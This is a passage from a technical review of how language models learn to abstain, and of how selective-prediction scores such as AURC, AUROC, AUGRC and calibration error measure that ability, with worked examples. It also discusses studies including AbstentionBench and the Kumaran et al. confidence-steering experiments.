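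The number of right answers lost after fine-tuning also varied between test sets. On 912 questions about diagrams, the fine-tuned model lost only 4 right answers and corrected 5 wrong ones. Because an abstention on an ordinary question counts as an error, these totals don't show how many of the original 719 errors became abstentions.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It tested models trained with Trust-Align, a method for training models to refuse when the retrieved documents don't support an answer. The 3-billion-parameter version abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before training, but it also declined more than half of the answerable questions (395).

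Before training, the model had failed on 56.8% of those 395 questions, which the trained version declined, compared with 50.9% of all the answerable questions. The second figure is what declining at random would have given. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the failure rates were 47.6% on the declined questions and 42.1% on all the answerable ones. Among answerable questions, the trained models were only about six percentage points better than chance at declining the ones they would have failed.

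That is even less than in the invented example at *k* = 60, where the marks beat chance by ten points. Trust-Align may simply have made the models reluctant to answer, and other methods could be more selective. Still, we would expect this pattern if the labels depend on the documents and not on the model's knowledge.

Abstention training can also go wrong if a question's wording reveals the label. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know" (2025)* describes models fine-tuned to abstain on questions about a robot's surroundings. The models scored well, but their scores barely changed when the researchers removed the images or replaced them with random ones. Simple classifiers given only the text did equally well. The models had learned which phrasings went with abstention and made little use of the images.

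Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, avoid this by giving the same question different labels. They used questions whose answers depend on several facts, and paired each one with four versions of the supporting text:

1. The text has no useful evidence, and the model should abstain.
2. The text has part of the evidence, and the model should abstain.
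3. The text has just enough evidence, and the model should answer.
4. The text has enough evidence plus some extra material, and the model should still answer.

Each question appears with both labels, so its wording can't predict which one applies. After training on 2,400 such questions, Qwen2.5 3B abstained on 93% of the texts with too little evidence and answered on 83% of the texts with just enough. A version trained only on answers never abstained.

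Training on the labels may also have removed some ordinary errors. On held-out answerable questions, answers that the text didn't support fell from 24.8% with answer-only training to 8.3% with the labels. Some of that drop could come from answering fewer questions, and the experiment used only one small model. Still, answerability and correctness can overlap, since a model that has learned to check whether the text supports an answer may also detect when it has misread the text.

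### What people label in AbstentionBench

The largest collection of labels of this kind shows how many situations they cover. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, reviewed 82 existing datasets and assembled a benchmark of 20, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Every question has a label saying whether a model should abstain. They sort the reasons into six groups:

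| Reason to abstain | What is wrong with the question |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | There is no agreed answer |
| False premise | It assumes something false |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a person's views or experience |
| Underspecified context | A necessary fact is missing, such as the weight of a dog whose dose depends on it |
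| Underspecified intent | It isn't clear what the user wants |

None of the six labels means that a particular model gets the question wrong. The "stale" label comes closest because it depends on when the model's training data ends, but people can assign it without checking the model's answers. For some mathematics and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues created the abstention label by deleting the information before the final question, which makes it unanswerable regardless of how hard the original was.

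The benchmark counts a reply as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by asking for the missing fact or pointing out a false assumption. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. They abstained more often on mathematics problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had gone out of date. This supports Wagner's distinction, since a model can know more and make fewer errors without getting better at recognizing which questions have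 no answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on, and abstention fell by an average of 24%, even on mathematics and science. The reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt while working on a question but still gave a definite answer. In other cases they made up the missing information. This may be because their training rewarded correct final answers but never rewarded noticing that a question had none.

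The models in that study are now old, but several 2026 studies found similar problems in newer ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models (2026)* compared ordinary and reasoning versions of six models. The ordinary versions did better on questions that called for abstention than on answerable ones, but the reasoning versions tended to do worse on them. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning training.

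*The Yes-Man Syndrome (2026)* gave six leading vision-language models 6,069 instructions for a robot, each with an image. The models abstained on 41.3% of the instructions that mentioned an object missing from the image, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object. Asking GPT 5.4 to reason for longer made it abstain less.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a Qwen model on questions with images and documents. No configuration closed even half the gap to human experts, but the gap is uncertain because the researchers estimated expert performance from other published results and didn't test any experts. *Abstain-R1* found that stronger reasoning models weren't consistently better on unanswerable questions, and that training specifically for abstention helped.

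These findings strengthen the case for hand-made answerability labels. If neither size nor general training reliably makes a model detect that a fact is missing, someone has to supply examples in which it is.

### From errors to unanswerable questions

Labels from a model's own errors sometimes teach it to decline unanswerable questions too, so a developer might hope to avoid labeling such questions by hand. *R-Tuning* (2023) tested its method on questions that contradict common sense or mention made-up concepts. The trained models refused 87% to 99% of them, while ordinary fine-tuned models refused 1% to 21%, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse. *BARREL* (2025) trained reasoning models to recognize the limits of their factual knowledge, and these models declined over 96% of a sample of SelfAware's unanswerable questions.

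This appears to conflict with the weak results that Kamath and colleagues got when they used confidence to find unanswerable questions. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. Made-up concepts are unfamiliar to a model, so a model that has learned to decline unfamiliar questions will tend to decline questions about them. Wagner found something similar with invented countries, where output confidence reached an AUROC of 0.90. However, a SQuAD 2.0 question is about a familiar topic and comes with a passage full of plausible answers, so it may not seem unfamiliar to the model.

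Some of these refusals may also reflect a general reluctance to answer. The results are encouraging, but they don't show that a developer can do without answerability labels, especially for ordinary-looking questions with false premises or missing details.

### Where hand-made labels fit

Hand-made labels work well when the input itself determines whether to abstain, as when a question leaves out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight, or a photograph shows something outside the task, but they work poorly for answerable questions that a particular model may get wrong. For these questions, the evidence suggests that the labels identify the model's errors somewhat better than chance but much worse than checking its answers does.

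That conclusion is partly indirect, because none of these experiments asked people to mark answerable questions that looked hard and then trained a model on the marks. The TAPS experiments by Zhang and colleagues didn't use such marks either, but their method could settle the question with a few additions:

1. Collect several thousand new questions with verified answers, and ask people to mark the fifth of them on which they think a model should abstain, without showing them its answers.
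2. Ask the model each question 20 times and count how many of the marked questions it usually gets wrong.
3. Make three training sets that give "I don't know" to the same number of questions, chosen by people, at random, or by the model's error rate.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the model on each set. Test all three copies on separate questions against a confidence threshold on the starting model, adjusting the threshold each time to match the copy's coverage.

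As in the TAPS experiments, the last step should also compare the share of declined questions that the starting model had got wrong.

The count in the second step would be informative on its own and requires no training. With 1,000 questions, 200 errors and 200 marks, random marking would catch about 40 errors, give or take 5, so even 60 would be clear evidence that people can pick out the model's errors better than chance. The researchers should make the same count for the questions on which the model is highly confident. If people catch a useful share of the errors there, hand-made labels would be worth adding to a confidence threshold, even if they catch fewer errors overall than the threshold does.

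## What selective-prediction scores show and what they leave out

Comparing two systems at one coverage level doesn't show which would do better at another, so researchers also use scores that summarize performance across all possible thresholds. These scores measure how well a system avoids errors, but a system can do well on all of them without estimating its own chance of being wrong.

### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

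Suppose an invented model answers ten questions and gets three wrong. To draw its risk-coverage curve, sort the answers by confidence and lower the threshold one answer at a time:

| Questions answered | Confidence of the newest answer | Newest answer | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Right | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | Right | 0% |
| 3 | 0.91 | Right | 0% |
| 4 | 0.90 | Wrong | 25.0% |
| 5 | 0.84 | Right | 20.0% |
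| 6 | 0.77 | Right | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.70 | Right | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.62 | Wrong | 25.0% |
| 9 | 0.55 | Right | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.41 | Wrong | 30.0% |

The curve plots the last column against coverage, and it doesn't always rise. Someone who can accept a risk of 15% should answer seven questions, even though answering only four would exceed the limit.

The area under the curve is the average of the ten risks, which is 0.153 here. If all three wrong answers had come last, the area would be 0.065, the lowest possible for a model with three errors in ten. If the confidence scores were random, the area would average 0.30, the model's overall error rate.

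AUROC for error detection compares every right answer with every wrong one. There are 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76.

### How accuracy affects the scores

A model that makes one error in ten and has random confidence would get an average area of 0.10. That is better than the 0.153 above, although the model's confidence is useless. The area can fall because a system is more accurate or because it is better at choosing when to abstain, so a lower area doesn't show which of these improved.

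In a real case, Kamath and colleagues trained a second question-answering model, adding 2,000 questions from another source to the training data. With a confidence threshold, its area (in percent) was 19.61, compared with 20.54 for the original model. But the best possible area also fell, from 9.64 to 8.83, because the new model made fewer errors. The excess over the best possible area hardly changed, from 10.90 to 10.78.

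Subtracting the best possible area doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy, however. If a model has error rate *e* and random confidence, its excess area on a large test set is

$$-(1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

Excess AURC is the area under a model's risk-coverage curve minus the smallest area possible at its error rate. When a model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are correct, the expected score is about 0.25 if it gets 30% of questions wrong and 0.09 if it gets 10% wrong, so the score depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the confidence.

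AUROC has the opposite limitation, because it ignores accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time with an AUROC of 0.85 ranks its answers better than one that is right 99% of the time with an AUROC of 0.70, but almost anyone would still prefer the second model.

### The gap to perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a system at each coverage with one that gives the same answers but accepts every right one before any wrong one. If the model's accuracy without abstention is *a*, the accuracy of this perfect ordering at coverage *c* is

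$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c)=\begin{cases}1 & c\le a\\ a/c & c>a\end{cases}$$

The ten-question model has an accuracy of 70%. At 70% coverage, a perfect ordering would give 100% accuracy, while the model's ordering gives six correct answers out of seven, a gap of 14.3 percentage points. At 80% coverage, a perfect ordering would give 87.5% accuracy and the model's gives 75%, a gap of 12.5 points. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives the excess area.

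Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise, where the input doesn't settle the answer and even the best possible model would sometimes be wrong
- approximation error, where the model falls short of that best possible model
- ranking error, where confidence puts answers that are likely to be wrong above answers that are likely to be right
- statistical noise from a finite test set
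- a remainder, mostly from imperfect training and from inputs that differ from the training data.

Only the ranking error is a fault of the confidence score itself. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question, and it is impossible to predict from the question which answers will be wrong. Its average gap at 70% coverage would be 30 points, but its ranking error would be zero. Perfect ordering is therefore often impossible.

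The five terms also interact. A larger network may both reduce approximation error and improve the ranking, so a developer can't assign each part of the gap to a single cause.

The researchers studied Bayes noise in real images using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled. At a given coverage, the networks were less accurate on images where the labels conflicted more. This approach uses human disagreement as a proxy for noise that no model could remove. That is only partly justified, because some disagreement comes from careless labelling.

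### Confident mistakes in the area

An error near the top of the confidence ranking raises the selective risk at almost every coverage level. In a test of 10,000 inputs, an error on the most confident answer adds about 14 times as much to the area under the risk-coverage curve as an error halfway down the ranking.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to averaging selective risk over all thresholds. They accept it as the right number for a single threshold, since it tells a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. For the average, they propose using generalized risk instead, which divides the number of wrong answers given by the number of all inputs, including the declined ones. If a model answers four of ten questions and gets one wrong, its selective risk is 25% and its generalized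 risk is 10%.

The area under this new curve depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

It is half the probability that, out of two inputs drawn at random, both are errors or one is an error with higher confidence than the other, which is right. Moving the three errors in the ten-question example shows the difference between the two areas:

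| Positions of the errors | AUROC | Ordinary area | Generalized area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9 and 10 | 1.00 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| 4, 8 and 10 | 0.76 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| 1, 9 and 10 | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

With errors at positions 4, 5 and 6, the ranking is worse than guessing. It still has a better ordinary area than a ranking that puts two of the three errors at the very bottom, because that ranking puts the third at the very top.

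Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets. Switching to the generalized area changed the top three methods on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse ordinary area, because of a few very confident errors out of 446. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so some of these errors may have been mistakes in the labels.

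Someone who plans to answer only the most confident 5% of inputs could reasonably want to weight high-confidence errors heavily, but it would be simpler to report selective risk at 5% coverage than to average over thresholds they won't use.

### Calibration error

A model is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and mean confidence:

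$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. With one bin above 0.8 and one below, the ten-question model has a mean confidence of 0.916 and an accuracy of 0.8 in the upper bin, and 0.61 and 0.6 in the lower one. Its ECE is half of 0.116 plus half of 0.01, or 0.063. (Real tests use many more answers and usually more bins.)

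A model can be well calibrated without ranking its answers usefully, and vice versa. If the model gave 70% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help it choose which questions to decline. If it halved all its confidence scores, its ECE would rise to about 0.32, but its risk-coverage curve would stay the same. A designer who finds the threshold from labelled examples needs only a good ranking. Chow's rule sets the threshold from the penalty for abstaining, so it also needs accurate confidence scores.

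Improving calibration may therefore do little for abstention. Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. On CIFAR-100, this greatly reduced calibration error but left the gap to perfect ordering almost unchanged, because it hardly changed how the answers ranked by confidence. Averaging five separately trained networks changed the ranking and reduced the gap the most.

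Calibration that varies between question sources hurts the ranking. When Kamath and colleagues' original model had a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on questions from other sources. Ranking all the answers together by confidence therefore places many wrong ones too high.

A model with a fairly low calibration error can still make confident mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models that judge whether a text contains a hallucination. Its decision models had an expected calibration error between 0.083 and 0.136, but most of them made 10% to 30% of their errors with at least 90% confidence.

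### Scoring against people's marks

All the scores so far compare abstentions with the model's errors. An evaluation can instead check whether a system abstains where people said it should. Take the earlier invented example of 1,000 questions, where the model gets 200 wrong and people mark 200 as too hard, including 60 of the errors. The table shows how four systems built on that model would do:

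| System | Agreement with the marks | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the marked questions | 100% | 80% | 17.5% |
| Declines exactly the questions it would get wrong | 72% | 80% | 0% |
| Declines 200 questions at random | 68% (average) | 80% | 20% (average) |
| Never declines | 80% | 100% | 20% |

The system that never gives a wrong answer scores only four points higher than random abstention, and lower than a system that never abstains. It loses credit for correctly answering 140 questions that people had marked as too hard, and for declining 140 unmarked questions that it would have got wrong. The system that follows the marks gets full credit for declining 140 questions it could have answered correctly and for giving wrong answers to 140 others.

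If the score counted only the share of marked questions that a system declines, the system that never abstains would no longer earn credit. But the system that declines its own errors would still score only 30%, compared with 20% for declining at random.

These problems don't arise when the marks identify questions with no correct answer, because the model can't lose credit for a right answer. But a good score still doesn't have to reflect self-knowledge. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that SelfAware labels a question about whether you like going to the mountains "unanswerable" whether a small model, a large model or a person is answering. They argue that sorting such questions is reading comprehension. This is a good objection to treating SelfAware as a test of self-awareness, although a user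 may still want a model that can sort them.

### Good scores without self-knowledge

Scoring against the model's own errors avoids the problem with people's marks, but it can't identify where the abstentions come from. In another invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions. Of these, 400 look hard, perhaps because they are long or about obscure subjects, and the model gets half of them wrong. The other 600 look easy, and it gets 5% of them wrong:

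| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Looks hard | 200 | 200 |
| Looks easy | 30 | 570 |

The model's overall error rate is 23%. Suppose the system declines every question that looks hard, and as a result answers 60% of questions (its coverage) and gets 5% of those wrong (its selective risk). It decides which questions to decline using only a surface cue, a visible feature of the question that anyone could check without knowing anything about the model.

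To calculate the AUROC, compare a random wrong answer with a random right one. The wrong one looks hard and the right one looks easy in 64.4% of pairs. In another 32.2%, both fall in the same group, and a tie counts as half:

$$\frac{200}{230}\cdot\frac{570}{770}+\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{200}{230}\cdot\frac{200}{770}+\frac{30}{230}\cdot\frac{570}{770}\right)\approx 0.80$$

Within either group, the AUROC is 0.5 because every question in the group gets the same score. The scores therefore can't identify which 200 of the hard-looking questions the model would answer correctly.

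The other measures don't show this. If the system reports 50% confidence for questions that look hard and 95% for the rest, its calibration error is zero. The area under its risk-coverage curve is 0.092, much better than the 0.23 expected from random confidence, and its generalized area is 0.061, compared with 0.115 for random confidence.

These scores can even be higher for the surface cue than for real self-assessment. Suppose a second system ignores how questions look and has an internal signal that ranks a right answer above a wrong one 70% of the time, both within and across the two groups. Its overall AUROC is 0.70, which is lower than the surface cue's, although only the second system can pick out errors among questions that look alike.

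The difference may not matter to someone who only wants fewer errors on this mix of questions, but it becomes important when the mix changes. A specialist might ask only questions that look hard. The first system would then decline all of them, while the second could still answer those where its confidence is highest. If the model later learns the obscure subjects, a system that relies on a fixed cue will still decline questions about them.

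Surface cues can be this informative in real tests. Seo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly, using only a representation of the question from sBERT, a separate model with about 23 million parameters. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, it reached 0.83, compared with 0.89 for a classifier that used Llama's internal activity. On this set, the question alone accounted for most of the improvement over guessing.

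Besides simple cues such as length or topic, a model might have learned which questions language models in general get wrong. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) separates confidence, which belongs to one model and its response, from difficulty for a whole population of solvers. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that, on factual tasks, models agree about what is hard, difficulty can be read from the surface of the question, and no signal specific to each model remains. If so, a model could predict many of its own errors by estimating how hard a question is for similar models.

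*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a pattern close to the invented example. Jeripity Venkata gave eight models 200 factual questions, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones, along with a document containing a false answer. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Across all the questions, confidence correlated with the subject's fame at 0.305, but the correlation came entirely from the difference between the two groups. Models tended to give a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, the correlation was −0.005.

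The model also showed some evidence of self-knowledge. On obscure subjects, its confidence had a correlation of 0.134 with whether it had known the answer before seeing the document. That accounts for only about 2% of the variation, although the five-point scale may have hidden part of the link. A single correlation over all the questions would have mixed this weak signal with the much larger effect of the subject's fame. Separating the two requires tests that compare questions of similar apparent difficulty or otherwise remove the surface cues.

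### Correct answers or the spread of human answers?

Every score based on errors also needs a definition of an error. Many datasets treat the answer that most people chose as the right one. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this practice makes calibration error misleading.

A hypothetical oracle knows exactly how people would vote on each input and gives those shares as its probabilities. For a face that 70% of people call surprised and 30% call fearful, it gives "surprised" 70%. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence on this face is only 70%. The gap counts as a calibration error of 30 percentage points. To remove it, the oracle would have to give "surprised" 100%, even though people disagree about the face.

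On the part of ChaosNLI taken from SNLI, the oracle scored worse than RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained for the task, even though the oracle represented people perfectly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa. ChaosNLI exaggerates the problem because its designers chose items on which earlier annotators had nearly split, but the same reasoning applies wherever people disagree.

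Baan and colleagues suggest three measures that compare a model's probabilities with people's votes on each item:

- the difference between the model's entropy and the entropy of the votes
- whether the model puts all the labels in the same order as people do
- the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities.

Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels, and a model gives the same labels 30%, 60% and 10%. The entropies are equal, so the first measure shows no difference. But the model reverses the order of the top two labels, and the distance between the two distributions is 0.3.

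Recalibrating RoBERTa with temperature scaling cut its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced its average distance from the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22. It produced fewer very bad matches with the votes, but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

Singh and Pakrashi apply a similar standard to decisions about when to trust a model and recommend that benchmarks include test sets with several annotations per input. They argue that, unless the truth is already known, a model's misplaced certainty matters even when it gives the right label, because a system in use has to decide before anyone knows whether the label is right.

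That reply explains why uncertainty estimates are needed, but it doesn't show that they should match human disagreement. Developers can estimate error rates on test inputs with known answers, and abstaining when the model is right reduces coverage without preventing an error. In the vision study, declining every CIFAR-10H image that divided people but not the networks would have meant about 630 abstentions for each error avoided. For FER+ faces, the same policy would have meant about 12, which could be acceptable in some uses.

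Whether correctness or human judgement is the better standard depends on what makes an answer right. A CIFAR-10 photograph shows a deer or a horse whatever people say, so correctness is the better test of a system meant to avoid errors. When a task asks how people see a face or whether they find a post hateful, there may be no right answer apart from their judgements, and treating a 55% majority as the truth hides disagreement that the user may need to know about.

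For that second kind of task, an evaluation could score each answer against a randomly chosen person instead of the majority. Answering "surprised" for the face above would then have a 30% risk, and the oracle's 70% confidence would be exactly right. Under Chow's rule, the oracle should abstain if the penalty for abstaining is less than 0.3 times the penalty for an error. This approach keeps the usual selective-prediction scores and accounts for human disagreement, but a developer must decide whose votes to count.

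Several annotations per input are useful under either standard, because they can also expose wrong labels like those behind some of the confident errors in CIFAR-10. Baan and colleagues ask for them in at least a small test set. The number of votes per input also matters. If people in general split 70 to 30 on an input, even the oracle would appear to be off by an average of 17 percentage points with only five votes, and by about 4 points with 100.

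## Testing whether abstentions follow the model's own uncertainty

A system may score well on selective prediction because it abstains when it is uncertain, or only because it abstains when questions look hard. Telling these apart requires testing both whether abstentions predict the model's errors better than visible difficulty does and whether changing the model's internal confidence changes how often it abstains.

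Either claim can be true without the other. A model may abstain whenever its confidence is low, even if its confidence is a poor predictor of which answers are wrong. A separate classifier trained on the model's past errors may decline the questions the model would get wrong without using the model's confidence.

Scores based on fixed answerability labels test neither claim, although researchers sometimes use them to measure self-knowledge. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, by how well abstentions match the labels in AbstentionBench. Its training method improved the match by 5.6 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. But as with SelfAware, the labels are the same for every model, so the gain doesn't show that the model got better at judging itself.

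### Confidence before the model can abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence drives abstention. The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and gave each one four possible answers. One question asks who received an engineering award in 2010, and the wrong options include Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

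The experiment had four phases:

1. The model had to choose one of the four answers. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, after correcting for general overconfidence using another 1,000 questions. They also showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
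3. The researchers raised or lowered confidence inside one of the models and watched how its abstentions changed.
4. They told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

Measuring confidence in the first phase, before the model can abstain, matters because having the option to abstain changes the probabilities. Once the model has that option, a low probability for every answer might result from the decision to abstain instead of causing it.

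Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. (They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.) They then used a logistic regression to predict which questions each model would decline in the second phase:

$$\Pr(\text{abstain})=\sigma\Bigl(\beta_0+\beta_C C+\beta_D D+\beta_R R+\sum_{i=1}^{10}\beta_i E_i\Bigr)$$

*C* is the model's confidence from the first phase and *D* is a difficulty score. *R* measures how closely the question matches text found by searching Wikipedia, and the ten *E* values summarize the question's meaning and form. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

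Confidence had the largest effect on whether GPT-4o abstained. Its standardized effect was 0.99, about ten times that of difficulty, the retrieval score or the strongest of the *E* values. A 10-point increase in confidence made GPT-4o about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain.

The table shows how well the regression predicted abstention for all four models. The measure is pseudo-R², which is 0 if the predictors don't help and 1 if they predict every abstention perfectly:

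| Model | Share of questions declined | Difficulty, retrieval and question features | Confidence added | Confidence in words also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.155 |

Confidence improved the prediction for every model, and confidence stated in words improved it further. The two kinds of confidence were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43), so each provided information that the other didn't.

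However, much of the models' behavior remains unexplained. In Gemma, internal activity just before the answer still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence. They don't know what extra information this activity contains.

### What the difficulty score measured

Kumaran and colleagues calculated each question's difficulty score by running GPT-4o on it 20 times, with the answers in different orders, and counting how often it was right. No people answered the questions or judged their difficulty, so the results can't show whether the models abstained on questions that people find hard.

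For GPT-4o, this score is the model's own success rate on the question, and it hardly predicted abstention. Used alone, it gave a pseudo-R² of 0.019, compared with 0.106 for the model's confidence on a single attempt.

The difficulty score is based on GPT-4o's success rates, so even for the other models it measures how difficult the questions were for GPT-4o. Gemma's own success rates, calculated the same way, had a correlation of only 0.44 with GPT-4o's. After the researchers accounted for confidence, difficulty still had a separate effect on Gemma's abstentions, and on DeepSeek's when the researchers stated a threshold.

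The controls for surface cues were also fairly weak. The ten question features captured only 23% of the variation in the full numerical description of the questions, and the Wikipedia search failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions, which then got a retrieval score of zero. But the confidence signal is less likely to come from a simple cue in the question, because Gemma's internal activity at the end of the question, before it processed the possible answers, didn't predict either kind of confidence. The signal appeared only after the model had processed the answers, so it could still depend on something visible in them, such as an obviously silly option.

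Every question also had a correct answer among its options, although the instructions warned that some might not. A missing answer therefore can't explain any of the abstentions, but the experiment also can't show what drives abstention on unanswerable questions, where Wagner found that confidence was a poor guide.

### Following confidence without catching errors

The models' abstentions followed their confidence but prevented surprisingly few errors. GPT-4o got 36.3% of the questions wrong when it had to answer them all, and 13.4% of them wrong when it could abstain, which it did on 56.6%. If its other answers stayed the same, abstaining prevented errors on 22.9% of all the questions, or about 40% of those it declined. Declining questions at random would have prevented errors on about 36% of those declined.

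The same calculation gives similar results for the other models:

| Model | Errors when answering everything | Estimated errors among declined questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 32% | 34% |
| Qwen 80B | 34% | 41% |

These are rough estimates because the models sometimes changed their answers between phases. GPT-4o's original choice was still its top choice among the four answers on 82% of the questions. Even so, the differences are so small that the models would probably have answered correctly on most of the questions they abstained from.

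Part of the reason is that the confidence signals were weak. On the test questions, the models' output probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75. For confidence stated in words, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.60. (The paper's main text gives GPT-4o a much higher AUROC, 0.90, without explaining the difference.) Stated confidence was barely better than guessing, yet it influenced abstention in all four models. A model can therefore follow its own uncertainty closely and still abstain on the wrong questions.

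### Changing confidence from inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other, so Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's confidence directly. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They subtracted its average internal activations on the low-confidence questions from those on the high-confidence questions to get a direction from low to high confidence. Then they shifted its activations in this direction or the opposite one while it answered 500 other questions, a technique called activation steering.

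Gemma normally abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

Steering had much less effect on accuracy. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered when steered to be most cautious, and on 53.7% when steered to be least cautious. These figures imply that the extra answers it gave when least cautious were right about 51% of the time, so the questions it declined when most cautious weren't much harder for it than the ones it answered.

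The researchers may have changed more than confidence. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so their direction could represent a general tendency to answer as well as the model's confidence in its answer. Changing that tendency would change abstention even if confidence had no effect.

Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these explanations statistically. They attributed about 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The result held when they accounted for difficulty. But the model abstains when the abstention option has the highest probability, so a drop in that probability is nearly the same thing as the outcome.

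A stricter version would find the direction using only forced answers, where the model could not abstain. If this direction still changed abstention when the model could abstain, that would be much stronger evidence that confidence causes abstention.

### Stating a threshold

In the last phase, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose and less on questions where their original confidence had been high. For GPT-4o, confidence and the threshold had almost equal standardized effects, at 1.09 and 1.03, compared with 0.05 for difficulty.

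The models didn't apply the thresholds accurately. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

$$T_{50}=1.80\,C-97.6$$

with both *T* and *C* in percent. At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%. GPT-4o was therefore declining half of these questions at a threshold where it should have answered them all. At the same confidence, the figure was 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek, which came closest to the correct value of 80%.

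Whether a model follows such instructions can also depend on their wording. Gemma rarely abstained with the prompt used for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. As with free abstention, the change in behavior affected accuracy only slightly. Each 10-point increase in the threshold raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's remaining answers by about 1.1%.

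### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

If a model has special access to its own uncertainty, it should predict its own errors better than a second model with the same information about it. Earlier work didn't always include this comparison. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced two widely used measures. One is the probability a model gives that a proposed answer is correct, and the other is its forecast, from the question alone, of whether it will know the answer. Both can work well without special access, because a second model might make the same predictions.

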